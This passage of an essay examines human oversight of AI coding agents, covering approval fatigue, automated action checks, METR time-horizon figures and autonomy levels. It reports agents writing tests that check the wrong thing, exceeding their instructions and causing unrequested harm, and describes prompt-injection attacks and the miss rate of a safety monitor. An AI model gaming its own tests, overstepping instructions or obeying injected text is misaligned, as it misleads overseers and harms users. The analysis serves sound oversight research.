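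*Human Centered AI Design in Reality* (2023), based on interviews at 12 Finnish AI companies, adds that human-centred work was often separate from technical development and that user requirements came mainly from clients rather than users. More recently, *Results-Actionability Gap* reports interviews with 19 people who evaluate products built on language models. Their methods included informal "vibe checks", and they often collected data they could not turn into improvements. Even good guidelines are of little use to a team that never meets its users or cannot act on what it learns from them.

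### Delegating a programming task

People have handed more work to agents in programming than in any other field. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions that businesses ran through the company's programming interface in early 2026. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can read a whole project, change its files, run commands and search the web. The next table compares each step of a typical task with Shneiderman's six rules.

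| Step | What happens | How it compares with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The programmer describes the change in ordinary language | Weak on consistency, since the same words can produce different code on different days |
| Plan | The agent reads the code and lists what it intends to change | Good display of intended actions before anything happens |
| Approval | The programmer or an automated check allows or blocks a command | Clear feedback on each action, but often little sign of its purpose |
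| Edits | The agent changes files and shows the lines it has added and removed | Quick, incremental and visible, though often too fast to follow |
| Tests | The agent runs automatic tests and repairs what fails | Good progress indicators, with a clear pass or fail |
| Review | The programmer reads the changes and accepts them or asks for others | A completion report, in the form of the agent's own summary |
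| Undo | The programmer restores an earlier version | Reversible for saved files, not for messages sent or live data deleted |

Coding agents meet more of the rules than one might expect from software that Shneiderman distrusts, largely because of tools that programmers had already built for working with one another. Version control, for example, stores each saved state of a project, so people can compare an agent's work with the earlier version and restore that version if needed.

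The rules work less well for requests and completion reports. A FilmFinder user can see every slider and soon learns what each one does, but a blank text box doesn't show what an agent can do well. When an agent reports that all the tests have passed, it may have written the tests itself, and they may check the wrong thing. A programmer who wants an independent check needs some tests that the agent cannot alter.

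Agents have also sometimes exceeded their instructions, so the programmer has to check what else changed as well as whether the requested feature works.

### How much agents can finish

The best-known early trial found that AI tools slowed programmers down. In the first half of 2025, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, followed 16 experienced programmers through 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with it. They had expected to take 24% less time, and afterwards still believed they had taken 20% less. The tools tested are long out of date, so the trial is now mainly useful as a warning that programmers' own reports of time saved can be wrong.

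METR began a second trial in August 2025. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though both differences could be due to chance. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. METR therefore concluded in February 2026 that its estimates of the time saved were unreliable and probably too low.

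METR also measures what agents can do alone. Its "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Most of the tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so METR had to find longer ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about one hour in March 2025.

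The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported the same rate earlier in 2026 and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, which had not happened by November.

These figures matter for control because, at a 50% success rate, somebody has to find out which half of the tasks failed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports similar results from inside a laboratory. Of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Knowing these separate rates, rather than only the average, lets a researcher supervise the serving code more closely.

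At Anthropic, engineers increasingly direct and review instead of writing code line by line. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) reports this from the company's securities filing, which also states that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Although lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, they are a fair measure of how much there is to read. If an engineer spent one hour a day in 2024 reading colleagues' code, reading 45 times as much at the same speed would take 45 hours a day. Engineers must therefore be relying on automatic checks, on other agents or on reading only some of the code.

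### What a human approval is worth

Claude Code originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval.

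Anthropic therefore tested whether people would block a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with an obviously dangerous one. The testers, who did not know what the study was measuring, blocked the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. An automated check, which uses an AI model to judge each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

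In this test, the person caught only six commands that the automated check missed. Stopping every command that either the person or the check rejected would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the automated check alone.

The same figures change the earlier calculation, which used Horvitz's rule and assumed that people answer correctly. If people catch only 13.6% of mistaken deletions, asking about an eight-hour loss is worthwhile only when the risk is above about 0.26%, rather than 0.03%. The rule also treats each question separately, but here every question made the next answer less reliable, so an agent that asks less often may get better answers.

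Paid testers working on someone else's code may have been less careful than programmers protecting their own. Anthropic also sells the product and designed the study. Its data from real sessions show the same pattern, but they cover only sessions that its safety system had already flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users of the two modes may also give their agents different work.

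Commenting on the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison accepted that the automated check was better than constant requests for approval but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worried more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file that it reads. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against recent Claude models with the check on. Only 0.09% succeeded without it, so most of the protection came from the models. The testers had prepared their attacks against an older model, and real attackers would adapt.

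In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the person. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Users of the same product reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of its requests for permission. A plan comes once, while the programmer is thinking about the goal, and is written in terms the programmer cares about, whereas a permission request interrupts other work for approval of a single command. The high rejection rate may partly reflect many poor plans, but it does show that people still change the course of the work at this stage.

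In Anthropic's study of agents in practice, experienced users both approved actions automatically and interrupted more often than new users. Full automatic approval rose from about 20% of sessions among new users to more than 40% among those with around 750 sessions, and interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.) Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much.

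Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring, which is plausible but not certain. When the agent doesn't ask for approval during a turn, users have fewer chances to redirect it without interrupting, so the rate could rise even if they watched no more closely. The agents also stop to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more often than people interrupted it, most commonly to offer a choice between approaches. This is Horvitz's second option in use, although nobody has shown that the questions come at the right moments.

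### One person and dozens of agents

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang propose grading an agent by the role it leaves to its user.

| Level | The user's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences when the agent asks |
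| 4 | Approver | Decides only on risky or blocked steps |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can stop the agent |

They treat the level as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. This is more useful than asking how autonomous "the AI" is, since the same model can run at any of the five levels. But the levels form a single scale, like Sheridan and Verplank's, and one session can involve several of them. A Claude Code user with automatic checks is close to an observer for each command but still decides on the plan. A person can also hold a role without performing it, as with the testers who were nominally approvers but let through 86% of dangerous commands.

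Liu and Xu offer a stricter test, in which control is meaningful only if people can understand what the system is doing, intervene effectively and trace responsibility for the result. They would let AI decide alone on low-risk routine tasks, require supervision for moderate-risk tasks, and leave the final decision on high-risk tasks to a person.

A programmer with one coding agent can pass this test, because they can read the plan, follow the main changes, stop the work and restore the earlier version. Shneiderman's word "supertool" suits this arrangement quite well, even though the agent chooses many of the steps. The arrangement also resembles the division of labour Licklider imagined with his computer colleague. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* summarises that division: people would set the goals, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, and computers would do the routine work.

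A person supervising dozens of agents does not have time to understand every change they make. If 30 agents each finish four changes a day, someone who spends an entire eight-hour day on review has four minutes for each of the 120 changes and no time to decide what the agents should do next. That person has to work like the manager of a large staff, setting goals, asking for reports and checking a sample.

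The comparison between agents and a staff has limits too. A manager can rely on employees partly because they have reputations to protect and can lose their jobs. Employees also make different mistakes, so one often catches what another has missed. Thirty copies of the same model may all miss the same mistake, and so may another copy that reviews their work. A different model or an ordinary test program would be a better reviewer.

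The number of agents one person can really direct therefore depends mostly on how easily someone can check the results. Proof-checking software can verify a formal mathematical proof regardless of who or what wrote it, as it did with Claude's invariant subspace paper, so a mathematician could direct many agents and still know that the proof is correct. No comparable program can confirm that a hospital's booking system is easy to use or that a payment system has no security holes. In those cases, a supervisor who adds agents soon has only nominal control over them.

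Responsibility is the easiest of Liu and Xu's three conditions to satisfy, because a company can put an engineer's name on every change. This is also a danger, because an engineer who has to answer for all of the work but cannot understand or stop most of it takes the blame for other people's decisions, including a manager's choice of how many agents to run. A company that wants real supervision could run only as many agents as its staff can check, and insert known faults to see whether the staff catch them.

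On the evidence so far, people directing coding agents have real control over goals and plans, less over finished work, and very little over individual commands. Maes expected people to give up control of the details, and this seems worthwhile when the work can be undone. It is less so when a single command can do lasting damage, which is why automatic checks matter more than asking a person to click to approve.

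Shneiderman has kept to his old objection to anthropomorphic language since chatbots arrived. In *On AI Anthropomorphism* (2023), an exchange with the IBM researcher Michael Muller, he argues that chatbots should not refer to themselves as "I", because this misleads people about what chatbots are and who is responsible for them. That is reasonable advice, but following it would not stop a coding agent from deleting a database. His 1997 advice is more useful for coding agents. He asked promoters of agents to show people what their agents were doing so that people could supervise them.

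He also said in 1997 that it was embarrassing that graphical interfaces still had no good way for ordinary users to record and reuse a series of actions. Coding agents can now provide something close to this. Someone who sorts invoices every month can ask an agent to do it, but will have to check its decisions each time. They can instead ask it to write a small program with visible settings, check that program carefully, and then run it every month. The agent does the part that Maes wanted to delegate, and the user gets the kind of predictable tool that Shneiderman was defending.
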